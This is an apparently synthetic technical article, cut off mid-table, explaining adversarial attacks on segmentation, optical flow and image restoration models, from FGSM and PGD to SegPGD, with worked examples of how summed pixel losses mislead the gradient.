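# Adversarial attacks on segmentation, optical flow and image restoration models: from FGSM and PGD to SegPGD and CosPGD

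## Bounded white-box attacks and the three kinds of model

An adversarial attack on an image model is a small change to an input image, computed to make the model's output wrong. Research on such attacks began with image classifiers, which give a single label for a whole picture. A change too faint for a person to notice can turn the right label into a wrong one. Many other vision models give an output at every pixel, which is commonly called pixel-wise prediction. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class such as road, car or sky to each pixel, an optical flow model estimates how far each pixel moves between two video frames, and an image restoration model computes a clean picture from a blurred or noisy one.

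A segmentation model makes 250,000 predictions for a 500 × 500 image, one per pixel, while a classifier makes only one. An attacker who wants to change all of them must do so within the same limit on alterations to the image. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) and *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) introduced two well-known attacks for this situation. Both attacks modify projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack on classifiers that developed from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

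### What the attacker knows and may change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines a threat model as a set of assumptions about an adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its weights. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient, which gives how much the model's loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) would change if each colour value in the image increased slightly. A black-box attacker has no such access and must query the model or attack a substitute. The paper recommends the white-box assumption because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not follow.

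As for capabilities, write the image as a list $x$ of $d$ colour values, each between 0 and 1, and the attacker's change as $\delta$. The attacker must satisfy two conditions:

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ form the epsilon-ball. The second condition keeps the result a valid image, so a pixel value of 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01, whatever the budget.

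The choice of norm determines what "small" means. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps of an 8-bit image. Some papers write this budget as 8, others as 8/255 or 0.031. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total change. A 100 × 100 colour image has 30,000 values, and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.0029 to all of them, which is less than one 8-bit step, or a change of 0.5 to only one. Changing all 30,000 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 5.4. Budgets in the two norms therefore can't be compared numerically, and the same $\ell_2$ budget allows less change per pixel as the image grows.

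The budget has to be small enough that the correct answer stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier can reliably label correctly.

Few real attackers would follow these rules. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complain that most papers on defences study toy games with no link to a specific security concern. One of their counterexamples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. Viewers tolerate crops and added borders, so the streamer has no reason to stay inside an epsilon-ball. Carlini and colleagues grant that the norm-bounded threat model is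 "highly limited", but defend it as a way to test for rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas a gradient-based search looks for one directly.

They also hold that a model which fails within the epsilon-ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. This judgement is somewhat less certain than it sounds, because a real attacker usually has more freedom in what to change but knows less about the model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) provide some support for it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They printed attacked images, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that a classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong, although the attack had not allowed for the printer or the camera. Still, a bounded attack on a segmentation or flow model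 is best read as a measurement of how far the model's output can move when its input barely changes. It is a poor predictor of real attacks on cars, because an adversary who can rewrite every pixel between the camera and the network presumably has easier ways to cause a crash.

A successful attack proves that a harmful input exists within the budget, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a better attack may still succeed. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a paper on attack ensembles for classifiers, says that one of the faults of current evaluation is that nobody can tell how close an attack comes to the true worst case. It treats robustness as a curve over $\varepsilon$, since a single budget shows only one point, and notes that a model hardened against changes spread over the whole image can remain weak against changes to a few pixels. Comparing the strength of two attacks therefore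 requires the same model, norm, budget and number of steps. Under those conditions, the attack that produces the worse output gives the more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

### From one gradient step to many

Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad\text{subject to the two conditions above,}$$

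where $f$ is the model and $y$ the correct output. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss with its linear approximation around the clean image. With $g = \nabla_x L(f(x),y)$ for the gradient,

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big) \;\approx\; L\big(f(x),y\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \delta_j\, g_j .$$

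Only the sum depends on $\delta$, and under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the attacker can choose each $\delta_j$ independently of the others. The best choice is to spend the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction in which the loss rises, $+\varepsilon$ where $g_j$ is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative. That is FGSM:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon \sum_j |g_j|$, or $\varepsilon m d$, where $m$ is the average size of a gradient entry and $d$ is the number of values in the input. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes do so much damage because this effect grows with the number of values while the budget per value stays the same. For example, a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the average gradient entry has size 0.001,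 a budget of 8/255 raises the linearised loss by 4.7. With cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, such a rise would take that probability from 0.9 to below 0.01. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all the gradient entries had size 0.001, randomly chosen signs would typically shift the loss by about 0.012, up or down.

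For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging perturbation in the $\ell_\infty$ ball. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but the same attack also made a deep network trained on all ten digits get 89.4% of the images wrong.

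Under an $\ell_2$ budget the same linear problem has a different answer. The attacker gains most by moving along the gradient itself, scaled to the length of the budget:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

Suppose an image has two values, the gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and the budget is 0.1. The $\ell_\infty$ step is (0.1, 0.1), which does not depend on the sizes of the gradient's entries. The $\ell_2$ step is (0.06, 0.08), which changes the second value more because the loss is more sensitive to it.

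The weakness of a single step is that the gradient holds good only near the clean image. By the edge of the epsilon-ball the loss may have curved away. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps of size $\alpha$, computed the gradient anew each time, and cut the image back to the permitted range after every step. They named this the basic iterative method (BIM), and other authors call it iterated FGSM. The method of Mądry and colleagues, PGD, has the same update but a random starting point inside the epsilon-ball. In the two norms it reads

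$$\ell_\infty:\quad x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g^t)\big), \qquad\qquad \ell_2:\quad x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\frac{g^t}{\|g^t\|_2}\Big),$$

with $g^t$ for the gradient at the current image $x^t$. The projection $\Pi$ returns a point that has left the epsilon-ball to the nearest point inside it. For $\ell_\infty$ this means clipping each value to the interval from $x_j-\varepsilon$ to $x_j+\varepsilon$. For $\ell_2$ it means shrinking the whole perturbation: if $\|x^t-x\|_2$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the attacker multiplies $x^t-x$ by $\varepsilon/\|x^t-x\|_2$. A second clip, to [0, 1], restores the valid image range. It cannot push the point out of the ball again, because the clean image lies in that range and clipping only brings values closer to it. The word "descent" in the name is a convention, as the attack climbs the loss, which amounts to descending its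 negative.

A single colour value shows how the methods differ. Suppose it is 0.500 in the clean image, the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255 (0.0314), the step size is 0.01 and the gradient stays positive. FGSM moves the value to 0.5314 in one step. An iterated attack that starts from the clean image moves it to 0.510, 0.520, 0.530 and then 0.540, which lies outside the ball, so the projection clips it to 0.5314. Stopping after three steps would leave it at 0.530, with part of the budget unused. If a random start puts the value at the lower edge, 0.4686, it needs seven steps to reach the upper edge. Step size and step count therefore belong in the description of an attack as much as the budget does. Kurakin and colleagues allowed for this by taking ten steps of 1 for a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, two more than it takes to reach the edge from the clean image.

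If the gradient keeps its sign throughout, the iterated attack ends at the same value that FGSM reaches in one step. The extra steps help when the sign changes along the way, because the attack can then reverse direction. How often that matters depends on the model and the budget. Mądry and colleagues observed that for small $\varepsilon$ the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same points as PGD. Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but accuracy did not fall further until the budget reached 32 on the 0–255 scale. By 128, accuracy was near zero, but people could not recognise the pictures either. The iterated attack did better than FGSM at every budget below 48.

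The gap between FGSM and PGD also appears on models that have some resistance. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) to harden a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps, with all attacks at a budget of 8/255. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

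They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images to see how much the starting point matters. The runs ended at different points in the ball but at similar loss values, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size often stalls before it reaches the highest loss it could. Their APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ and adds momentum. At set checkpoints, if progress has slowed, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 classifiers, and the user chooses only the number of iterations.

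Everything so far describes an untargeted attack, which pushes the output away from a reference, here the correct answer, and accepts any error. A targeted attack pushes it towards a result $y^{\text{tgt}}$ that the attacker has picked. The attacker puts the target in place of the correct answer and goes down the loss instead of up:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(f(x^t),\,y^{\text{tgt}})\big).$$

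For $\ell_2$, the scaled gradient again replaces the sign. Kurakin and colleagues introduced their targeted version because untargeted errors on ImageNet can be uninteresting, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. A targeted attack on a pixel-wise model needs a target for every pixel. This can be a whole segmentation map or, in an example from Agnihotri and colleagues, a flow field of zeros, which would mean that nothing in the scene moves.

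### Three tasks and their scores

| Task | Input | Output at each pixel | Usual training loss | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation | one image | a probability for each class | cross-entropy, averaged over pixels | pixel accuracy, mIoU |
| Optical flow | two consecutive frames | horizontal and vertical displacement | distance between predicted and true displacement | EPE, F1-all |
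| Image restoration | a degraded image | restored colour values | absolute or squared difference from the clean image | PSNR, SSIM |

A segmentation model predicts a set of class probabilities for each of the $H \times W$ pixels in an image of height $H$ and width $W$, and labels each pixel with its most probable class. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label. For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that belong to the class in both the prediction and the ground truth (the human-made labels), divided by the number that belong to it in at least one of the two. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the average of this ratio over the classes.

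An attack can lower mIoU a good deal by wiping out rare classes. If an image has eight road pixels and two pedestrian pixels, and an attack makes the model label all ten as road, pixel accuracy is 80%. The IoU is 8/10 for road and 0 for pedestrian, so the mIoU is 40%. If the attack instead makes the model label two of the road pixels as pedestrian, accuracy is again 80%, but the IoUs are 6/8 and 2/4, so the mIoU is 62.5%. Papers on segmentation attacks commonly report both accuracy and mIoU, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

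Optical flow has numbers for outputs. The prediction at a pixel is a vector $(u,v)$, the displacement in pixels from the first frame to the second, and the end-point error (EPE) is its distance from the vector $(u^*,v^*)$ used for comparison:

$$\text{EPE} = \sqrt{(u-u^*)^2+(v-v^*)^2}.$$

If the true motion is (10, 0) and the model predicts (13, 4), the EPE is 5 pixels. Benchmarks report the average over the image. An untargeted attack is designed to raise this average, and a targeted attack to lower the EPE measured against the target.

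F1-all, a score from the KITTI driving benchmark, is the percentage of pixels whose flow is clearly wrong, meaning that the EPE is at least 3 pixels and also at least 5% of the length of the true vector. The name refers to flow and is unrelated to the F1 score used in classification. The prediction (13, 4) counts as wrong, but an error of 4 pixels on a true motion of 100 pixels does not, because it is only 4%. Average EPE alone cannot show whether an attack has damaged the whole flow field or only a small part of it. For example, if 100 pixels each move by 10 pixels, an attack that shifts one prediction by 500 pixels and leaves the rest perfect gives an average EPE of 5 and an F1-all of 1%. An attack that shifts every prediction by 5 pixels gives the same average EPE but an F1-all of 100%.

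An optical flow model takes two frames, so the threat model must also state whether the attacker may perturb one or both, and whether both receive the same perturbation.

A restoration model returns a picture of the same kind as its input, with the blur, noise or rain removed. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts the mean squared error (MSE) between the output and the clean picture into decibels. For values between 0 and 1,

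$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}.$$

An output that is off by 0.01 everywhere has a PSNR of 40 dB, and one that is off by 0.1 everywhere has a PSNR of 20 dB. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the PSNR between the attacked and unattacked inputs is always at least 30.1 dB. If the PSNR between the corresponding outputs is much lower, for instance 15 dB, the network has amplified the perturbation.

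PSNR treats all errors of equal size alike. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures in brightness, contrast and pattern. For windows $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$,

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $c_1=0.0001$ and $c_2=0.0009$ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. The score of a picture is the average over its windows, and identical pictures score 1. Consider a window in which half the values are 0.4 and half are 0.6. One faulty output adds 0.2 to every value. Another swaps light and dark, so that 0.4 becomes 0.6 and the reverse. Both are off by 0.2 everywhere and have a PSNR of 14 dB. The first has an SSIM of 0.95, since the pattern survives, and the second has −0.91. For both scores a lower value means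 a stronger attack, as long as the comparison is with the clean picture and not with a target.

PGD needs no change to run on any of these models, since the attacker can add up the losses $\ell_i$ of the individual pixels and use the total as $L$. Gu and colleagues write the segmentation loss as the average

$$L = \frac{1}{H\times W}\sum_{i=1}^{H\times W} \ell_i .$$

Summing the loss gives the same attack as averaging it, because a constant factor changes neither the sign nor the direction of the gradient. How closely the loss tracks the score depends on the task. In restoration, PSNR is computed from the squared error, and in flow the loss is usually close to the EPE, so raising the loss worsens the score. Segmentation scores such as pixel accuracy and mIoU count labels, and a label changes only when another class overtakes it. Their gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't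 guide the attack. The attacker must instead increase cross-entropy, which *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) calls a surrogate loss. Over thousands of pixels, this loss can keep rising while hardly any more labels change.

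## What goes wrong when pixel losses are simply added up

The simplest way to attack a segmentation model is to run FGSM or PGD on the sum of its pixels' cross-entropies. One PGD step under an $\ell_\infty$ budget is then

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x \sum_{a} L_{\text{CE}}(u_a, y_a)\Big).$$

Here $y_a$ is the true class of pixel $a$, and $u_a$ holds its logits, the raw class scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Every pixel has equal weight in the sum, but a pixel that the attack has already fooled usually contributes much more to the gradient than one it has not yet fooled.

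### Early attacks and the belief in inherent robustness

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, ran attacks of this kind on eight architectures, using two standard datasets: Pascal VOC, which has internet photographs with 21 classes, and Cityscapes, which has street scenes filmed from cars with 19 classes. They tried FGSM and iterated FGSM, both untargeted and with each pixel's least likely class as the target, at $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.25 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. They ran the iterated attacks on the short schedule that Kurakin and colleagues had used on classifiers, which takes ten steps at a budget of 8.

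Even with a budget of 0.25, which is usually too small to change any 8-bit colour value, the attacks removed at least 9% of every model's IoU. At a budget of 8 on Pascal VOC, the iterated least-likely-class attack left FCN8, an early segmentation network, with 15.2% or 26.4% of its clean IoU, depending on which classifier it was built on. One version of Deeplab v2, which processes the picture at three sizes and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel, retained 21.5% of its IoU under this attack and 53.1% under FGSM.

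Arnab and colleagues recommended some models for safety-critical use because of their "inherent robustness". The phrase refers to differences among segmentation models, where networks with residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer) were more robust than those without. Later papers interpreted it more broadly. Gu and colleagues cite Arnab and colleagues as showing that standard segmentation models are inherently robust, and Matyasko and colleagues write that early attacks created the mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

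The belief had some support, because perturbations transferred poorly between models and even between image sizes. Arnab and colleagues computed an iterated attack on the half-size branch of Deeplab v2 and applied it to the full-size branch, which kept 100% of its IoU. Poor transfer protects a model from an attacker who lacks its weights, but not from a white-box attack.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) also gave a theoretical reason why the space of adversarial perturbations is "presumably smaller" for segmentation than for classification. Each output pixel depends on a large patch of the input, and these patches overlap, so the attacker can't choose the perturbation separately for each output pixel. The researchers therefore hadn't expected single noise patterns that work on many images to exist, but they managed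 to compute them. One kind made the model output the same street scene whatever the input. Another deleted all pedestrians and left the rest of the segmentation mostly unchanged.

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) repeated this as "much smaller", without the "presumably". Another survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), kept the qualifier and added that the perturbations still worked on unseen images with high probability. The point about overlap is sound, since fooling every pixel at once is harder than fooling a single output. But the model isn't necessarily robust, because a rare perturbation can still be easy to find with a gradient.

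Finally, the attacks ran for only a few steps. Agnihotri and colleagues later reran BIM, the version of PGD without a random start, on an adversarially trained segmentation model called DDC-AT, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 0.01. The model's mIoU fell from 75.98% on clean images to 51.57% after four steps, 39.07% after six and 26.90% after ten, so stopping at four steps would have given almost twice the mIoU measured after ten. Four steps are enough to reach the edge of the epsilon-ball from the clean image, so the later drop came from better perturbations, not larger ones.

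### Two attacks that avoided the plain sum

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, had already published an attack that leaves fooled pixels out, which they called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). For each image they draw a random reassignment of classes, so that every true class $l$ gets a wrong class $l'$ as its target. All the dog pixels in a picture might get "train", for instance. With $f_c$ for a pixel's logit for class $c$, the attack then lowers

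$$\sum_{n \in \mathcal{T}} \big(f_{l_n} - f_{l'_n}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ contains only the pixels that still have their true label. At each iteration the attacker works out $\mathcal{T}$ afresh, computes the gradient over those pixels, scales the step so that its largest entry is 0.5, and adds it to the image. A pixel that returns to its true label therefore rejoins the sum. The attack stops when no pixel has its true label, or after 200 iterations.

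DAG reduced the mIoU of an FCN model from 65.49% to 4.09%. Randomly rearranging the same perturbations left it at 65.47%, so the damage came from their pattern, not the amount of noise. The 4.09% figure is not comparable with those of Arnab and colleagues, because DAG accumulates small steps without a fixed epsilon-ball. Xie and colleagues justified leaving out the fooled pixels as a way to save computation, not as a fix for a faulty loss.

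Metzen and colleagues noted that the loss gradients of different pixels may point in opposite directions, and that cross-entropy keeps rewarding extra confidence at pixels where the model already predicts the attacker's target. The gradient from those pixels can then cancel the gradient that would change the remaining ones to the target. They set a pixel's loss to zero once the model predicted the target there with a confidence above 0.75. They also weighted the pixels of the objects to be hidden by $\omega$ and the background pixels by $1-\omega$. Their paper came five years before SegPGD, which gives correctly classified and misclassified pixels different weights.

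### Why fooled pixels dominate the gradient

Gu and colleagues argued against using the summed loss for untargeted attacks, and Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) formalized the argument in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. The argument starts from the fact that cross-entropy has no upper limit. If $p_y$ is the probability of the true class, a pixel's loss is $-\ln p_y$, which is 0.11 at $p_y = 0.9$, 3.0 at 0.05 and 9.2 at 0.0001. With two classes, lowering $p_y$ from 0.05 to 0.0001 on one pixel that is already misclassified adds as much to the sum as lowering it from 0.55 to 0.45 on 31 pixels, which changes all 31 predictions.

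This alone would not mislead the attack, which follows the gradient and not the value of the loss. The difference of logits in DAG has no upper limit either, but its gradient with respect to the logits has the same length, $\sqrt{2}$, at every pixel in the sum. For cross-entropy the length varies. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \sum_a L(u_a,y_a) = \sum_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{ak}}\,\nabla_x u_{ak},$$

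where $K$ is the number of classes. The last factor gives how the logits respond to the image, which depends on the network. The derivative in front of it gives how the loss responds to the logits, and it acts as a hidden pixel weight. For cross-entropy it equals $p_k$ for each wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the true class. These entries always add up to zero, so the length of the vector is the sensible measure of a pixel's influence. Croce and colleagues bound its square:

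$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L_{\text{CE}}\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y).$$

The true class contributes exactly $(1-p_y)^2$. The wrong classes share the remaining probability, $1-p_y$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they share it evenly, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound holds because a probability squared is never larger than the probability. Both bounds are zero when the model is certain of the true class, and both grow as $p_y$ falls. A pixel classified correctly with high confidence therefore has almost no gradient, while one classified wrongly with high confidence has a gradient of length between 1 and about 1.41.

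With two classes, the one wrong class gets all the remaining probability, and the gradient length is exactly $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$. If pixel A is classified correctly with a true-class probability of 0.9, and pixel B is misclassified with a true-class probability of 0.05, their gradient lengths are 0.141 and 1.344, so B's gradient is 9.5 times as long as A's. With the 21 classes of Pascal VOC, the ratio lies between 6.9 and 13.1, depending on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes.

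Now suppose that a change to the image that lowers A's logit for its true class, relative to the other class, raises B's by the same amount. Since B's gradient is larger, an attack on the summed loss moves in the direction that increases B's loss and decreases A's.

| State | $p_y$ at A | $p_y$ at B | Summed loss | Misclassified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.10 | 1 |
| After following the summed gradient | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.63 | 1 |
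| After moving the other way | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.80 | 2 |

Following the gradient raises the summed loss by half but moves A further from being misclassified. Moving the other way makes both pixels wrong, because B stays misclassified even after its loss drops somewhat. The summed loss there is nearly the lowest along this line, so an attacker who increases it in small steps moves away from the only region where both pixels are wrong.

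Real attacks are less extreme, since most colour values do not affect two pixels equally and oppositely. But the imbalance grows as an attack fools more pixels. If half of an image's pixels are like A and half are like B, the pixels already fooled account for about 90% of the total gradient length. Gu and colleagues tracked the loss during attacks on an adversarially trained PSPNet, another segmentation network, and found that the misclassified pixels dominated it. This supports the argument only indirectly, because they measured shares of the loss, not the gradient.

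### How PGD behaves over 100 iterations

If this account is right, PGD on the summed loss should make quick progress at first and then slow down while some pixels are still classified correctly. Agnihotri and colleagues ran it for up to 100 iterations with a budget of about 8/255 and a step size of 0.01. The table gives the mIoU in per cent on Pascal VOC, except for SegFormer, which they tested on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes.

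| Model and attack | 3 steps | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3, PGD | 10.69 | 8.00 | 7.02 | 6.84 | 6.79 | 7.01 |
| DeepLabV3, APGD | 13.74 | 8.67 | 6.50 | 6.11 | 5.30 | 5.14 |
| PSPNet, PGD | 13.79 | 7.59 | 5.44 | 4.48 | 3.80 | 3.72 |
| UNet, PGD | 23.18 | 14.58 | 8.21 | 5.57 | 4.14 | 3.60 |
| SegFormer, PGD | 3.38 | 1.76 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The attack stalled on DeepLabV3, where mIoU was 7.02% after 10 iterations and 7.01% after 100. The remaining accuracy was not real robustness, since attacks that weight the pixels differently brought the same model's mIoU much lower within the same budget. A second DeepLabV3 in the same paper behaved similarly, going from 7.63% to 7.39%.

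In one example image, 40 iterations of PGD against DeepLabV3 relabelled most of the picture as a single class. That class was really present in part of the image, and the prediction there was still correct. This looks like the two-pixel conflict on a larger scale. Pushing the whole image towards "dog" fools every pixel except those of the dog, and the many pixels already fooled keep adding to the gradient in that direction.

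The attack did not stall on every network. Between 10 and 100 iterations, the mIoU of PSPNet fell by about a third, that of UNet by more than half and that of SegFormer by three quarters. The absolute drops were small because the scores were already low, but the attack was still flipping labels. On DeepLabV3, the loss is not the only cause of the plateau. Some of it probably comes from PGD's fixed step of 0.01, which is almost a third of the budget, since APGD, which adapts its step size and adds momentum, started more slowly but kept lowering the mIoU, to 5.14%. It is unclear why the other networks did not plateau as well.

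### When a rising loss still flips labels

The argument holds only if the gradients of different pixels conflict. Where they agree, a step that raises the loss at a misclassified pixel with a large gradient also raises it at correctly classified neighbours, and this is probably common within a single object. The sign in the $\ell_\infty$ update also limits interference between pixels. A colour value that affects only pixel A moves by the full step $\alpha$ however small A's gradient is, so B can interfere only through values that affect both. An $\ell_2$ update lacks this protection because it scales the whole gradient at once, which leaves A's part with a small share of the step.

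Early in an attack on a good model, most pixels are still correct, and their number can make up for their small gradients. If 93 of 100 pixels are like A and 7 are like B, the correct ones still account for more than half of the total gradient length. Pixels the model is unsure about are also easy to flip. B's gradient is only about twice as long as that of a correct pixel with $p_y = 0.55$, where the two-class gradient length is 0.64, but 95 times as long at $p_y = 0.99$, where it is 0.014. The summed loss should therefore work well early on and on uncertain pixels, but fail on the confident pixels that remain.

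In a targeted attack the imbalance is reversed. The attacker lowers the cross-entropy to the target, and with two classes the gradient length is $\sqrt{2}$ times one minus the target's probability. The gradient therefore shrinks as a pixel approaches the target, and each pixel that has reached it contributes little. Many such pixels together can still matter, which may be why Metzen and colleagues leave them out altogether.

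A classifier avoids this problem in both cases because, as Metzen and colleagues pointed out, it has essentially only one output. The sum has a single term, so no other output's gradient can oppose it. The gradient's length does not matter, because PGD keeps only its sign or direction. The loss also closely matches the attacker's aim. With two classes, the label is wrong exactly when the loss exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Raising the loss further wastes effort but does not hinder the attack.

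Croce and colleagues add that a loss whose gradient fades at very wrong predictions helps against segmentation models but would be a poor choice in classification, because it makes confident wrong predictions very difficult to change. The problem with summing pixel losses thus arises because many outputs share one perturbation. A universal perturbation against a classifier has to work on many images at once, so it would presumably involve the same conflict.

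## SegPGD: different weights for correct and incorrect pixels

Gu and colleagues designed SegPGD to keep misclassified pixels from dominating the gradient by giving their losses less weight. It multiplies the loss of every correctly classified pixel by $1-\lambda$ and the loss of every misclassified pixel by $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ rises from 0 to almost 1/2 as the attack runs. The early steps therefore work mainly on pixels that the model still classifies correctly, and the last steps weight all pixels nearly equally.

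### One iteration of the attack

The attacker chooses the number of iterations $T$ in advance and starts, as in PGD, from the clean image plus random noise within the epsilon-ball. Each iteration $t$, from 1 to $T$, has five steps:

1. Run the model on the current image and take the most probable class at every pixel.
2. Compare these labels with the ground truth and split the pixels into a correct set $C$ and a wrong set $W$.
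3. Compute the weight $\lambda(t) = (t-1)/2T$.
4. Combine the pixels' cross-entropies $\ell_i$ into the weighted loss
$$L_t = \frac{1-\lambda(t)}{H\times W_{\text{img}}}\sum_{j\in C}\ell_j \;+\; \frac{\lambda(t)}{H\times W_{\text{img}}}\sum_{k\in W}\ell_k ,$$
where $H$ and $W_{\text{img}}$ are the height and width of the image.
5. Move every colour value by $\alpha$ along the sign of the gradient of $L_t$, then project the result back into the epsilon-ball and the valid image range.

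The attacker splits the pixels into correct and incorrect again at every iteration, so a pixel's weight changes as soon as it switches groups. An iteration takes about as much compute as one of PGD, since the split needs no extra pass through the network.

Since the update keeps only the sign of the gradient, what matters is the ratio of the two weights:

$$\frac{\lambda(t)}{1-\lambda(t)} = \frac{t-1}{2T-t+1}.$$

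Plain PGD gives wrong and correct pixels equal weight. In SegPGD, the ratio of a wrong pixel's weight to a correct pixel's weight starts at 0 and stays below 1 throughout the attack. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of segmentation and detection models, describes the method differently, with wrong pixels weighted higher late in the attack. That would require a $\lambda$ above 1/2, which the original schedule never reaches.

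The schedule also depends on $T$. At iteration 20, $\lambda$ is 0.475 in a run of 20 iterations but 0.095 in a run of 100, so a long attack stopped early weights the pixels differently from a short attack run to completion.

### Why wrong pixels keep some weight

Gu and colleagues report that setting $\lambda$ to 0 throughout, which removes fooled pixels from the loss, does not work well, because pixels fooled early can become correct again a few iterations later. Raising the loss on a fooled pixel gains the attacker nothing, but leaving the pixel out does not protect it from the next step, since neighbouring outputs depend on the same colour values. If the model only just misclassifies the pixel, a small change can restore its true label. The pixel then rejoins the loss and the attack flips it again, perhaps at the expense of others.

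Croce and colleagues warn of the same oscillations. To guard against them, *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) drops a pixel from the loss only once the model misclassifies it with a probability of at least 75%. Below that threshold, the gradients of other pixels could push the pixel back into the right class.

According to Gu and colleagues, a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1/2 can fail for a similar reason. Once most of the image is wrong, a low weight on the wrong pixels lets some of them slip back. They therefore let the weight grow, and besides the linear schedule they propose a logarithmic and an exponential one:

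$$\lambda(t)=\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{t-1}{T}\Big), \qquad\qquad \lambda(t)=\tfrac12\Big(2^{(t-1)/T}-1\Big).$$

All three start at 0 and approach 1/2. The table gives $\lambda$ for an attack of 20 iterations. Its last column continues the example of pixel A (correct, with a true-class probability of 0.9) and pixel B (misclassified, with a true-class probability of 0.05). In plain PGD, B's gradient is 9.5 times as long as A's.

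| Iteration | Linear | Logarithmic | Exponential | B's pull relative to A's (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
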